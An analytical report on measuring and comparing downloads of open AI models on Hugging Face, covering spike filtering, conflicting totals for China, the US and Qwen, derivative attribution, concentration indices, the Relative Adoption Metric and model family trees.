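*The ATOM Report* tracks about 1,500 prominent language models and excludes embedding models such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Its main cleaning step is identifying days with abnormally high downloads. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, published by Interconnects, the newsletter behind the report, calls the download count "a very noisy metric" but the best one available.

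The filter uses the interquartile range, the distance between the value a quarter of the way up a sorted list (the first quartile, Q1) and the value three-quarters of the way up (the third quartile, Q3). A few extreme days barely affect this range, so it is a good measure of ordinary variation. The report uses a multiple of 2.5. In the usual form of the method, a day is a spike if its downloads exceed

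Q3 + 2.5 × (Q3 − Q1).

Take an invented model with these downloads over 11 days:

100, 110, 90, 105, 95, 120, 100, 900, 110, 95, 105

Sorting them gives 90, 95, 95, 100, 100, 105, 105, 110, 110, 120, 900. The median, or middle value, is 105. Q1 is 95, the middle of the five values below the median, and Q3 is 110, the middle of the five above it. The interquartile range is therefore 15, and the limit is 110 + 2.5 × 15 = 147.5. Only the day with 900 downloads exceeds it.

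The analyst must then decide what to do with that day. The report's description of its method does not specify this, and the choice affects the total:

| Treatment of the spike | Total over 11 days |
|---|---:|
| Keep it | 1,930 |
| Lower it to the limit | 1,177.5 |
| Replace it with the median | 1,135 |
| Remove the day | 1,030 |

The filter flags unusually high counts whatever their cause. The 900 might come from a faulty script, or from 800 students starting a course. Real interest is especially likely to be flagged just after a release. Suppose a new model has 5,000, 3,000, 1,500, 800, 400 and 300 downloads on its first six days and then settles at around 200 a day. After two months, Q1 might be 190 and Q3 210, which puts the limit at 260. The filter would then flag all six opening days, which total 11,000 downloads, even though an analyst studying adoption might want to measure that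 early interest.

A filter that looks for unusual days misses steady automated downloads. If a test system downloads a model 1,000 times every day, no day stands out, and all 30,000 monthly downloads stay in the data. The rolling window filter would remove them once the model was a year old. A sensible analyst keeps the raw series and reports each result with and without each filter, since the difference shows how much the result depends on the cleaning.

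### Joining filtered and unfiltered data

*The ATOM Report* filters the download history that Hugging Face supplied, which ends on 10 July 2025. From August 2025 onwards, it calculates monthly increases from its own scraper's data and adds them to the earlier total without filtering them. The slope of the resulting line can change where the two sources meet for reasons unrelated to demand, even though the line has no visible break.

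Suppose a model has 100 million raw downloads every month, and the filter removes 20 million of them. The line climbs by 80 million a month before the join and by 100 million afterwards. Monthly growth would appear to rise by 25 per cent even though the download rate had not changed. Filtering the later data in the same way, or leaving the whole series unfiltered, would avoid this.

The join between the filtered and unfiltered data affects one of the report's best-known findings, that cumulative downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American models in late July 2025. The exact date is uncertain because it falls between the end of the filtered history and the first month of unfiltered increases, and the report does not describe the method used for the three weeks in between. The later Chinese lead is much more certain, because it had reached 428 million downloads by March 2026, and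 a filter would have to remove 37 per cent of China's total and nothing from America's to erase it.

### Two totals in the same report

*The ATOM Report* gives two totals for downloads of its tracked models between November 2023 and March 2026 and does not reconcile them. Its description of the data says "over 3 billion", while its results give 2.04 billion, the sum of 1.15 billion for China, 723 million for the United States and 163 million for Europe.

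If the larger figure is a raw total, filtering could explain part of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Only downloads from before August 2025 were filtered, and the filtered total was still just 339 million in March of that year. To account for the missing 960 million or more, the filter would probably have had to remove more of the downloads from before August than it kept.

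The regional figures also leave out any tracked models from developers outside China, the United States and Europe. To account for the gap by itself, that group would need about as many downloads as Qwen, the most popular family, which has 942 million. A third possible explanation is that the larger total includes early downloads missing from the monthly series, because Hugging Face supplied past figures for only six organisations. None of these explanations is confirmed. The 2.04 billion figure is safer to quote because its parts are known and add up.

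The total in *The ATOM Report* is close to the 2.2 billion in *Economies of Open Intelligence* only by coincidence, so neither confirms the other. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 851,000 models of every kind since 2020 and removes repeated downloads by the same user, while *The ATOM Report* covers about 1,500 language models since late 2023 and keeps the repeats.

### Nvidia's purchase and control of the data

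Hugging Face decides which requests count as downloads, when to correct past totals and which researchers may see internal records. Nvidia may soon make those decisions, as it announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to a staff retention scheme. The price is roughly 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of $150 million, according to *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026).

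In the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, also pledged that Hugging Face would continue to support different cloud services and makes of chip, in addition to the promise of openness to every model builder. Developers would not have to use Nvidia's hardware to build or deploy models through the platform. The announcement also describes Nvidia as the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models.

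None of these pledges covers download data. Nvidia could honour them all and still close the public API to scrapers, change the counting rule or stop supplying records to researchers. There is no sign that it plans to, and Hugging Face could do the same today under its present owners. But Nvidia's ownership would change the incentive, because Nvidia would have an interest in how its own models rank, and the request records could show which companies are trying models tuned for a competitor's chips.

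US antitrust officials are examining the deal. On 28 October, Stan (2026) cited Reuters in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writing that the Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. A day later, 方 (2026) reported in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* that the department had announced neither a formal challenge nor a "second request", the demand for further information that begins an in-depth merger review. On 4 December, the companies still aimed to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory clearance, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

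Researchers who may need a history of downloads have good reason to start saving daily snapshots before any change in the rules or terms of access. An independent series will preserve the earlier public totals, and a few months of overlap will help analysts estimate the effect of the change.

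## Comparing models, developers and countries by downloads

Two analysts with the same cleaned download data can rank developers differently because each has to decide which models to include, which months to cover, who gets credit when someone downloads a derivative, and which country a developer belongs to. These choices explain much of the disagreement among the best-known figures, and rankings are often published without stating all of them.

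### Models, periods and countries

*The ATOM Report* covers only models that generate text. Among the heavily downloaded models that *Economies of Open Intelligence* examined in detail, text generators accounted for 20.3 per cent of downloads in 2025. Image generators had 23.0 per cent, and models that classify text or convert it into numbers for search had 22.9 per cent. The country with the most downloads of text generators may therefore not have the most downloads across the whole hub.

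Some popularity rankings use likes instead of downloads. Hugging Face reported in its autumn review that Qwen3.8-27B gained more than 13,000 likes in its first month, faster than any earlier model on the hub. This record is little evidence of how often people load the model.

The choice of period can change the size of a lead several-fold. *The ATOM Report* counts downloads since November 2023, and by March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen family had about twice as many as Meta's Llama (942 million against 476 million). Hugging Face counted roughly nine times as many downloads for Qwen as for Meta in the first seven months of 2026. The two counts also cover different models, but much of the difference arises because only the cumulative total includes downloads from 2024, when Llama was popular.

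An analyst must also decide which accounts belong to each developer. Google's BERT, for example, is in the google-bert account, so a search of the google account would miss it.

Both studies assign an organisation to the country of its headquarters. *The ATOM Report* calls this an imperfect proxy. It also oddly places AI21 Labs, which is based in Tel Aviv, in the United States, and Hugging Face, which is based in New York, in Europe. Hugging Face's small language model SmolLM2-135M had 13 million downloads by May 2026. Counting those downloads as American would cut Europe's total of 163 million by 8 per cent and raise America's by less than 2 per cent.

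To protect privacy, *Economies of Open Intelligence* does not assign individual users to countries. It also has a separate category for groups that work online or across borders and have no main headquarters. *The ATOM Report* does not need to handle either case because it tracks only models from named developers.

### Who gets credit for a derivative

Recursive attribution credits a derivative's downloads to the base model it came from, however many steps lie between them. If d(m) is the number of downloads of model m itself, its total under this rule is

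T(m) = d(m) + the sum of T(c) for every model c made directly from m.

Suppose an Alibaba model has 1,000 downloads, a university's fine-tuned version of it has 400, and a hobbyist's GGUF copy of the university's version has 600. By uploader, Alibaba has 50 per cent of the downloads, the university 20 per cent and the hobbyist 30 per cent. Recursive attribution adds the downloads of all later versions to each model's own, so the university's model has 400 + 600 = 1,000 and Alibaba's has 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000. Alibaba's share is then 100 per cent, and the ranking must leave out the university's total because Alibaba's already includes it.

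A merge of models from two developers needs an extra rule for crediting its downloads. Giving each developer half of them keeps the shares adding up to 100 per cent, while giving each developer all of them counts the same downloads twice.

The rule matters most for accounts that repackage other people's models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* ranks developers by downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. The account lmstudio-community, which converts existing models to run in the program LM Studio, comes first with 16.4 per cent. DeepSeek is second with 9.6 per cent and Qwen fourth with 4.6 per cent. Recursive attribution would credit most of lmstudio-community's share to the developers of the original models.

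Recursive attribution can also move downloads from one country to another. The largest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 is built on Meta's Llama and had 4.6 million downloads by May 2026. *The ATOM Report* assigns downloads to the organisation that released the model, so it counts these as Chinese, while recursive attribution would count them as American. Other downloads would move from the US to China, because most American releases in 2026 with more than 100 billion parameters are built on Chinese models, according to The AI Wire.

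*Economies of Open Intelligence* uses recursive attribution in its charts of market share over time. Its ranking of developers evidently credits the uploader instead, since a repackager ranks first, which would be very unlikely under recursive attribution.

### China's lead over the United States

Four published comparisons put China ahead, with between 17 and 56 per cent of downloads. The lowest figure is from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which gives China 17.1 per cent and the United States 15.8 per cent for models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Hugging Face's spring report gave China 41 per cent. A summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, *China is winning the open source AI race*, adds 36.5 per cent for the United States and gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026.

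The public dashboard that accompanies *Economies of Open Intelligence* puts China at 44.2 per cent of downloads for 2025 and the United States at 27.9 per cent, according to a table reproduced in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. The cumulative totals in *The ATOM Report* are 1.15 billion downloads for China and 723 million for the United States, or about 56 and 35 per cent of the 2.04 billion total.

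The table below also shows each country's share after removing downloads that can't be assigned to a country, because the model was uploaded by an individual or by a group with no headquarters.

| Downloads counted | China | US | No country | China, if these are removed | US, if these are removed | China ÷ US |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New models, year to August 2025, repeats removed | 17.1% | 15.8% | 57.6% | 40.3% | 37.3% | 1.08 |
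| Spring report, year to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | Not stated | – | – | 1.12 |
| Public dashboard, 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% | 21.1% | 56.0% | 35.4% | 1.58 |
| Tracked language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% | None | 56% | 35% | 1.59 |

**From 17 to 41 per cent.** China's lead relative to the United States is almost the same in the first two rows, although the shares themselves are very different. The spring report attributes about half of all-time downloads to users and groups without a clear location. If the same were true of the past year, China and the United States could not have 77.5 per cent of all downloads between them. Hugging Face may have left out the unlocated downloads, or it may have assigned derivatives to the country of the base model's developer, as it did for popular derivatives in a chart described in its *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*.

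The figures in *Economies of Open Intelligence* favour the first explanation. Without the unlocated downloads, they become 40.3 and 37.3 per cent, each within one percentage point of the spring report's figures. The periods differ by six months, so the match is not conclusive.

China's lead in that study is also fragile. It is 1.3 percentage points, while 57.6 per cent of downloads are not assigned to any country. Assigning them all would put the United States first if its share of total downloads rose by over 1.3 points more than China's.

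The dashboard and the study both count downloads only in a model's first year, but the dashboard uses public counts, which include repeated downloads by the same user. China's 2.7 billion downloads were 44.2 per cent of the dashboard's total for 2025, so that total was about 6.1 billion, nearly three times the number the study counts over five years.

These repeats seem to favour the repositories of large developers. Individual users account for 33.8 per cent of downloads in the study but 13.9 per cent on the dashboard, and online groups' share falls from 23.8 to 7.2 per cent. The hub's counting rules would produce this shift, because scripts that reload an original model keep adding downloads, while repackaged GGUF files mostly do not. The later period also contributes, because Qwen's downloads grew quickly in the last months of 2025.

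With unlocated downloads excluded, the dashboard's shares almost exactly match those in *The ATOM Report*. Some of this agreement must be chance, since the dashboard covers every kind of model for a year and the report covers about 1,500 language models for more than two years.

Subtracting the ATOM totals for March 2025 from those for March 2026 gives downloads for a period closer to the spring report's. China gained 1,053 million downloads in that year, the United States 546 million and Europe 98 million, so China's share was 62 per cent and America's 32 per cent. Using the closer period therefore widens the gap between the two sources. The remaining difference must come from which models they include, how they treat repeat downloads or how they handle derivatives.

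The evidence supports a large Chinese lead in recent downloads of language models from established developers. But across all kinds of model, with repeated downloads removed, China and the United States were close to level in the year to August 2025.

### Three totals for Qwen

*The ATOM Report* puts Qwen's downloads at 942 million between November 2023 and March 2026. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion in 2026 alone, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам*, an article on a Russian technology site. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion in six months, according to Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*.

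Growth after March cannot fully explain the difference between the first two totals. *The ATOM Report* lists the ten most-downloaded models in each of seven size classes on 23 May 2026. The lists include 27 Qwen models, with a combined 1.32 billion all-time downloads. Even if all of those downloads had happened in 2026, the same models would have had to gain another 730 million by the end of July to reach Hugging Face's figure. That is more than 300 million a month, twice what the whole Qwen family gained in February.

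Hugging Face's total almost certainly covers more models. Qwen publishes embedding, image and speech models, which *The ATOM Report* leaves out. The report also removed unusual spikes from its data up to July 2025, which lowers its cumulative total but not its count of downloads in 2026.

Even the name of a model family can cover different models in different sources. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used the dashboard and found that people downloaded the smaller Qwen2.5 models more than 750 million times in 2025. The Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters in the ATOM lists had only about 620 million all-time downloads by May 2026. Less popular versions could explain some of the difference, but the dashboard figure may also include copies and derivatives that other people uploaded.

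Alibaba's 3 billion is the hardest total to check, because Rai's article gives no breakdown. It averages 500 million downloads a month, while Hugging Face's figure for the year averages about 290 million. Alibaba may have added downloads from ModelScope, its own model hub, or counted downloads of models derived from its own.

The 3 billion may also be a lifetime total that someone mistakenly described as a six-month one. According to the ATOM figures, Qwen had reached 788 million downloads by the start of February 2026. Adding Hugging Face's 2.045 billion for the year gives 2.83 billion. This sum counts January twice and omits Qwen's earlier image and embedding models. A lifetime total slightly above 3 billion would fit these numbers well, though Alibaba's reported statement doesn't confirm this.

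Rai attributes the 3 billion to an email from Alibaba and takes only the rival figures, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, from Hugging Face. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, instead attributes the 3 billion to Hugging Face's August report, a more authoritative source than the claim had. Comparing 3 billion with 227 million would make Qwen's lead over Meta 13 to 1, but with Hugging Face's own figure for Qwen, it is 9 to 1.

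### Measuring concentration

Economists summarise how unevenly a market is divided with indices that reduce all the shares to one number. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

It equals 1 if one participant has everything and 1/n if n participants have equal shares. Some publications multiply it by 10,000. For the regional totals in *The ATOM Report*, the shares are 0.565 for China, 0.355 for the United States and 0.080 for Europe, so

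HHI = 0.319 + 0.126 + 0.006 ≈ 0.45.

Three equal regions would give an index of 0.33. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal participants that would produce the same value, about 2.2 here.

Downloads with no country can change the index more than any real shift in the market. Using the national shares in *Economies of Open Intelligence* for the year to August 2025, there are at least three defensible results:

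| Treatment of downloads with no country | HHI |
|---|---:|
| Treat each user and online group as a separate, very small participant | 0.06 |
| Treat all users as one participant and all online groups as another | 0.23 |
| Remove them and recalculate the national shares | 0.32 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality across all participants, including the smallest. It is 0 if every model has the same number of downloads and approaches 1 if one model out of many has them all. With n models sorted from fewest downloads to most, and xᵢ as the number for the model in position i,

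G = 2(1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / [n(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)] − (n + 1)/n.

If four models have 1, 1, 1 and 97 downloads, the weighted sum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 388 = 394, so G = 788/400 − 1.25 = 0.72. The HHI is 0.94. If people upload 96 more models that nobody downloads, the Gini coefficient rises to 0.99, while the HHI stays the same. A rising Gini coefficient on a hub may therefore reflect many unused uploads rather than a larger share of downloads for the top models.

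On Hugging Face, 1.5 per cent of repositories account for 99.2 per cent of downloads, according to The AI Wire's digest of the August report. The site has 2.96 million repositories, so the top group contains about 44,000. These percentages imply a Gini coefficient of at least 0.977 (0.992 − 0.015), which assumes that downloads are equal within the top group and equal within the rest. Any inequality inside either group would raise it. Friedman calculated only about 0.78 for 30-day downloads, mainly because his sample contains just the 3,000 most-downloaded models. The top ten had 24.8 per cent of downloads in that sample.

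A similar statistic in Hugging Face's spring report appears to be wrong. The report attributes 49.6 per cent of all downloads to the 200 most-downloaded models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes the same percentage to a sample of 2,875 models, built by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks. Downloads are still heavily concentrated, but in about 14 times as many models as the spring report implies.

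*Economies of Open Intelligence* tracks both indices over time for models, developers and countries. Downloads were most concentrated at all three levels before late 2022. In that period, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads, and the top 100 developers had over 90 per cent. The release of the image generator Stable Diffusion then led thousands of people to publish their own adapters and variants. Concentration fell, most sharply in early 2024, and the share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty grew from 20 per cent to more than 50 per cent. Concentration began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen gained downloads. Together they accounted for 14 per cent of downloads of that year's new models.

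The study reports an HHI in 2021 of around 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, but these figures are probably swapped. If the top three developers had at most 60 per cent between them, the developer index could not exceed 0.36. A value of 0.6 is possible for countries, since the United States alone had more than 60 per cent.

All these trends depend on the study's rolling window filter, so older models from the same developers may still dominate the unfiltered totals.

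### Why small models dominate

Models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for about 1 per cent. TheCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* notes that these figures cover only repositories that declare a parameter count. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found a declared size for only 23.6 per cent of models and estimated most of the others from file size.

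*Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* found an even higher share in a different sample. Among the 50 most downloaded accounts, models under one billion parameters received 92.48 per cent of downloads, again counting only models of known size.

Much of this comes from the jobs small models do. They power search, as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 does, and they sort documents and label images inside other software. They also run on ordinary hardware. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 500 million parameters takes up one gigabyte, while DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, takes up over 600 gigabytes even at 8 bits.

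Automated tests add to download counts, and a repository's age also affects them. The AI Wire reports that thirteen of the 25 most-downloaded repositories in 2026 date from 2022, and none from 2026. Some of the thirteen are probably older, because the hub has no true creation dates for repositories created before March 2022.

There are also far more small models to download, so overall totals exaggerate how far a leading small model is ahead of a leading large one. In its spring report, Hugging Face compared the median downloads of the top ten models in each size range. The median for models with 1 to 9 billion parameters was only about four times the median for those above 100 billion.

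Very small models are less dominant when the comparison covers only text generators. In *The ATOM Report*, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are the largest group, with 33.8 per cent of downloads, and all models below 10 billion together account for about 75 per cent. Qwen leads below 10 billion parameters with 44 per cent of downloads, while DeepSeek leads above 250 billion with 47 per cent. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than all the models from OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined.

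The mean can hide this pattern. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few downloads of very large models can produce such a gap. If 97 people download a model with 0.4 billion parameters and three download DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, the mean is 20.5 billion and the median is still 0.4 billion.

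### The Relative Adoption Metric

Because small models get so many downloads, a raw count says little about whether a large new model has done well. *The ATOM Report* addresses this with the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM), which compares a model with popular models of similar size at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t).

D(m, t) is the number of downloads model m has gained t days after release. C₁₀(b, t) is the cutoff for its size class b. To find it, the report takes 20 of the most-downloaded models in the class, counts each model's downloads t days after its own release, and uses the tenth-highest count. A score above 1 means model m has more downloads than the tenth-placed model had at the same age. The report uses tenth place because one extremely popular model can distort an average but barely affects this cutoff.

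There are seven size classes, and the report calculates scores at seven ages from 7 to 365 days. Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters released in February 2026, belongs to the class from 1 to 5 billion:

| Days since release | Downloads | Cutoff for the class | RAM |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 166,000 | 24,000 | 6.97 |
| 14 | 751,000 | 84,000 | 8.93 |
| 30 | 2.4 million | 500,000 | 4.80 |
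| 60 | 6.3 million | 1.5 million | 4.09 |

At seven days, 166,000 divided by 24,000 is about 7. (The report uses unrounded numbers.) Between day 14 and day 30, downloads more than triple, but the score halves because the cutoff grows even faster. A falling RAM score therefore does not mean people have stopped downloading a model.

The metric is useful for finding large models that would be easy to miss in a ranking by total downloads. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had 429,000 downloads after seven days, which was modest compared with the leading small models but 19 times the cutoff for its class. After 180 days, its score was still high, at 20.

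**Size boundaries.** The cutoffs, worked out from the published scores, do not fall steadily as models get larger. At seven days, the cutoff is about 22,000 downloads for models with 100 to 250 billion parameters and 61,000 for those above 250 billion. MiniMax M2.1, a Chinese model with 229 billion parameters, had 93,000 downloads and scored 4.2. A model with the same downloads and 251 billion parameters would have scored 1.5.

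The classes are also based on total parameters, although many large models activate only some of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B activates about 3 billion of its 35 billion, so it runs much faster than a conventional model of the same total size. Its score of 10 at seven days may partly reflect this speed advantage over the older models in its class.

DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days. Its RAM score never rose above 0.6 in that time, and the report describes it as underperforming. But the same report lists it with 16 million downloads on 23 May 2026, the fourth-highest total in its class. Unless the two figures cover different repositories, nearly all its downloads came after its last RAM score. These later downloads could be real adoption or automated traffic, and RAM cannot distinguish them because it is based on download counts and shares their faults.

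The set of reference models can shrink at later ages because some models are too new to have reached them. If this makes the calculated cutoff fall, the report keeps the earlier, higher value. For models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, the cutoff is about 475,000 at both 60 and 90 days. GPT-OSS 120B's score rose from 13.7 to 21.7 between those ages, but a rising cutoff would normally have offset some of that increase.

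Developers often publish the same model in more than one number format, each in its own repository, and the report adds their downloads together when it scores a new release. It counts 6.4 million downloads for Qwen3.5-397B after 90 days, but its list of top models gives the main repository 3.8 million on 23 May, when the model was about the same age. That list suggests that the cutoff comes from single repositories. If so, the model's score of 5.85 compares the combined downloads of several repositories with a cutoff based on individual ones. Counting only the main repository would lower the score to about 3.5.

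Downloads of the models tracked in the report rose sixfold in the year to March 2026. A new model may therefore get more early downloads than an older one did simply because more people and programs now use the hub. If the cutoff comes from a 2024 model and the market has since grown sixfold, a new model with the same market share at the same age would score 6. Comparisons of scores are fairest between models released at about the same time.

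The method has changed as well. Hugging Face's spring report describes RAM results using the median of the top ten models, while *The ATOM Report* now divides by the tenth-place figure. Among models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, the top-ten median is 60.5 million total downloads and tenth place is 39.4 million, so switching from the median to tenth place would raise a score by about half. The ATOM team also plans to update its reference models every quarter, so a RAM score should be reported with the date of its baseline. The scores here use the baseline from the second quarter of 2026.

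## Building family trees from declared parent models

To credit a derivative's downloads to its base model, analysts need to know which model it came from. On Hugging Face, this information comes mostly from labels that uploaders attach to their own models. Analysts can join these labels into a family tree for each base model, which also lets them count its derivatives directly.

### The base_model tag

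Uploaders usually name a model's parent in a block of settings at the top of the model card. An uploader who writes `base_model: Qwen/Qwen3-8B`, for example, declares that the model came from the version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. Hugging Face turns the line into a tag, which its API returns with the model's licence, languages and other details.

Hugging Face recognises four relations between a child model and its parent: finetune, adapter, quantized and merge. The uploader can state the relation, and otherwise the hub infers one. The hub then adds a tag that includes the relation, alongside the tag that only names the parent. In a list of new uploads from August 2026, for example, the model zunzuncito-maple-preview-2bit has both `base_model:deepgrove/maple-preview-2bit-mlx` and `base_model:finetune:deepgrove/maple-preview-2bit-mlx`. Both tags describe the same link, so an analyst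 who counted tags would count this derivative twice.

The parent-model tag is only the uploader's claim and can be wrong. Many derivatives have no tag, so a tree built from tags is a minimum estimate of a family's size.

### From tags to a graph

The API lists models in pages of up to 1,000, so a program has to request one page after another. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected 1.86 million models this way. Their data take up about 500 megabytes without the model card text and 10 gigabytes with it, so an ordinary laptop can handle it.

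The next task is to make model names consistent. Google's BERT was once listed as `bert-base-uncased` and is now `google-bert/bert-base-uncased`. If older derivatives still declare the old name, BERT's derivatives will appear as two separate families. The hub redirects requests for renamed repositories, so a program can look up each declared parent and record its current name.

Each distinct pair of parent and child then becomes an arrow in the graph. If a model names itself as its parent, or two models name each other, the arrows form a loop. A model cannot be its own ancestor, so the analyst should remove those links and check the models by hand.

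A merged model has several parents, so a graph that includes merges is not strictly a tree. Laufer and colleagues keep only the first-listed parent when they measure the shape of model families, although the order of the list may mean nothing. This choice has little effect on overall download figures, because merged models accounted for only 1.3 per cent of 2025 downloads among the popular models that *Economies of Open Intelligence* examined. It can matter more for a family that hobbyists often merge.

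A declared parent may be private, deleted or misspelled. If the analyst simply drops the link, the child looks like a base model trained from scratch. Adding a placeholder for the missing parent is better because it keeps the parent's children together. The analyst should also search older snapshots for the tag naming the missing model's own parent.

### A family of eight models

Suppose a developer publishes a model called Base, and other people upload seven models with these tags:

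| Model | Declared parent | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Base | finetune |
| Poet | Base | adapter |
| Base-GGUF | Base | quantized |
| Legal-French | Legal | finetune |
| Legal-GGUF | Legal | quantized |
| Legal-French-GGUF | Legal-French | quantized |
| Blend | Other, Legal-French | merge |

"Other" is an unrelated developer's base model. The family's size is eight, counting Base. Base has three direct children: Legal, Poet and Base-GGUF. The depth is the number of links in the longest path down from Base. One such path runs through Legal and Legal-French to Legal-French-GGUF, so the depth is three.

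The number of derivatives depends on the counting rule:

| Rule | Derivatives of Base |
|---|---:|
| Every descendant | 7 |
| Every descendant, with merges assigned to the first-listed parent | 6 |
| Every descendant except quantized versions | 4 |
| Direct children only | 3 |
| Rule in *The ATOM Report* | 2 |

*The ATOM Report* counts a derivative only if its declared parent is on the report's list of about 1,500 prominent models. It also requires more than five lifetime downloads and leaves out copies in formats for local use, such as GGUF and MLX (a format for Apple computers). Legal and Poet would qualify if each had enough downloads. Legal-French probably would not, because its declared parent, a stranger's fine-tune, is unlikely to be on the list.

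If the owner of Legal deletes it, only Poet and Base-GGUF stay connected to Base, and the other four derivatives lose their connection. The count of Base's descendants then falls from seven to two, although only one model has disappeared. An older snapshot that includes Legal's tag would restore the connection.

### The shape of real families

In Laufer and colleagues' data, one of IBM's Granite 3.1 models has 146 derivatives across five generations. Eighteen are direct children, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantized versions. The other 128 all descend from two of the fine-tunes.

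Most families are wide and shallow. The study found 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent. In 40,922 of these, the parent was also a fine-tune with a declared parent, so about four in five fine-tunes came directly from a model at the top of its tree. A few families are nearly 40 generations deep.

FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs, had the most direct children of any model. Qwen's large totals come from adding up many family trees. Developers usually train each size of a model separately, so Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B are the roots of two different trees. An analyst who wants a total for all of Qwen has to decide which roots to include.

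### Measuring resemblance between relatives

To test whether relatives resemble each other, the study compared their metadata, the short labels that record details such as task, licence and language. It turned each model's metadata into a list of numbers, one for each common term. The number is how often the term appears, divided by the fraction of all models that have it, so a match on a rare label counts for more than a match on a common one. For two such lists, v and w, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

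similarity = (v · w) / (|v| |w|).

It is 1 if the two lists are in the same proportions and 0 if the models share no terms.

Suppose half of all models have the label "text generation", one in 20 has "Korean", one in 20 has the Gemma licence, and one in ten has the MIT licence. The four labels then have weights of 2, 20, 20 and 10. A parent has the first three labels. Two children both keep "text generation" and "Korean" but replace the Gemma licence with MIT. Each child's similarity to its parent is

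(2² + 20²) / (√804 × √504) ≈ 0.63,

while the two children have a similarity of 1 to each other.

Across the hub, Laufer and colleagues found that members of a family were much more alike than random pairs of models, but siblings were more alike than parent and child. If changes were random, each child would differ from the parent in its own way, and siblings would be less alike than parent and child. They conclude that people who modify models tend to change the same things in the same direction.

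The method may explain some of the result. The compared metadata include the base_model tag, which siblings share but their parent lacks. People who fine-tune with the same software also get many of the same automatic labels. The measure compares descriptions of models, so it cannot show whether their weights or behaviour are similar.

### How licences, languages and documentation change

The study compared the licences of parent and child models across 320,065 links and found that they differed in 15 per cent of them, or about 48,000 cases. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. For each pair of common licences, the study also recorded which direction of change was more frequent. In 132 of the 140 pairs, that direction was down a single ranking of 20 licences, which had Google's Gemma licence and several Llama licences near the top.

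Models under the Gemma licence most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allow almost any use. The Gemma licence prohibits some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. An uploader can't cancel those terms by choosing a different label, so a company that wants to use a derivative should check the licence of every model above it in the tree.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. But some uploaders may have chosen a familiar licence without reading the original licence, and the metadata does not show why they chose it.

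Child models tend to list fewer languages than their parents. Base models often list many, while their fine-tunes list one or a few, most often English. The study measures the change between parent and child as the fraction of their combined languages that only one of them lists. If a parent lists English, French and Korean and its child lists French, Korean and Thai, then two of the four languages, English and Thai, appear in only one list, so the change is 0.5.

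This does not prove that the fine-tunes have lost the other languages. An uploader who trains on English examples may list only English, even if the model still answers in Korean. *Economies of Open Intelligence* has the same ambiguity in its data, because it instructed annotators to record only the languages used to make the derivative. Researchers would have to test a fine-tune to find out what it can still do.

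A child's model card is also shorter than its parent's, by about 5,000 characters on average, or roughly half. About 30 per cent of derivatives have cards labelled as automatically generated. Across the hub, a third of models have no card. Nearly all models in family trees have one, partly because uploaders usually declare the parent in the card. A derivative without a card is therefore likely to be missing from its family tree.

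### Two counts of Qwen's derivatives

Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen in its August 2026 report, according to a passage quoted by Constellation Research, a technology advisory firm. Google is second with 82,506. Qwen's total is 2.6 times Meta's, which puts Meta at about 58,000. Alibaba put the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 300,000 in an emailed statement reported by Fortune (2026).

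Alibaba may be including models on other hubs. CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, gives both figures and describes the smaller one as "on Hugging Face alone". If both figures were counted the same way, other sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope would have to host nearly 149,000 Qwen derivatives, about as many as Hugging Face does. Alibaba may also have counted copies of the same derivative on different hubs, or models that have since been deleted.

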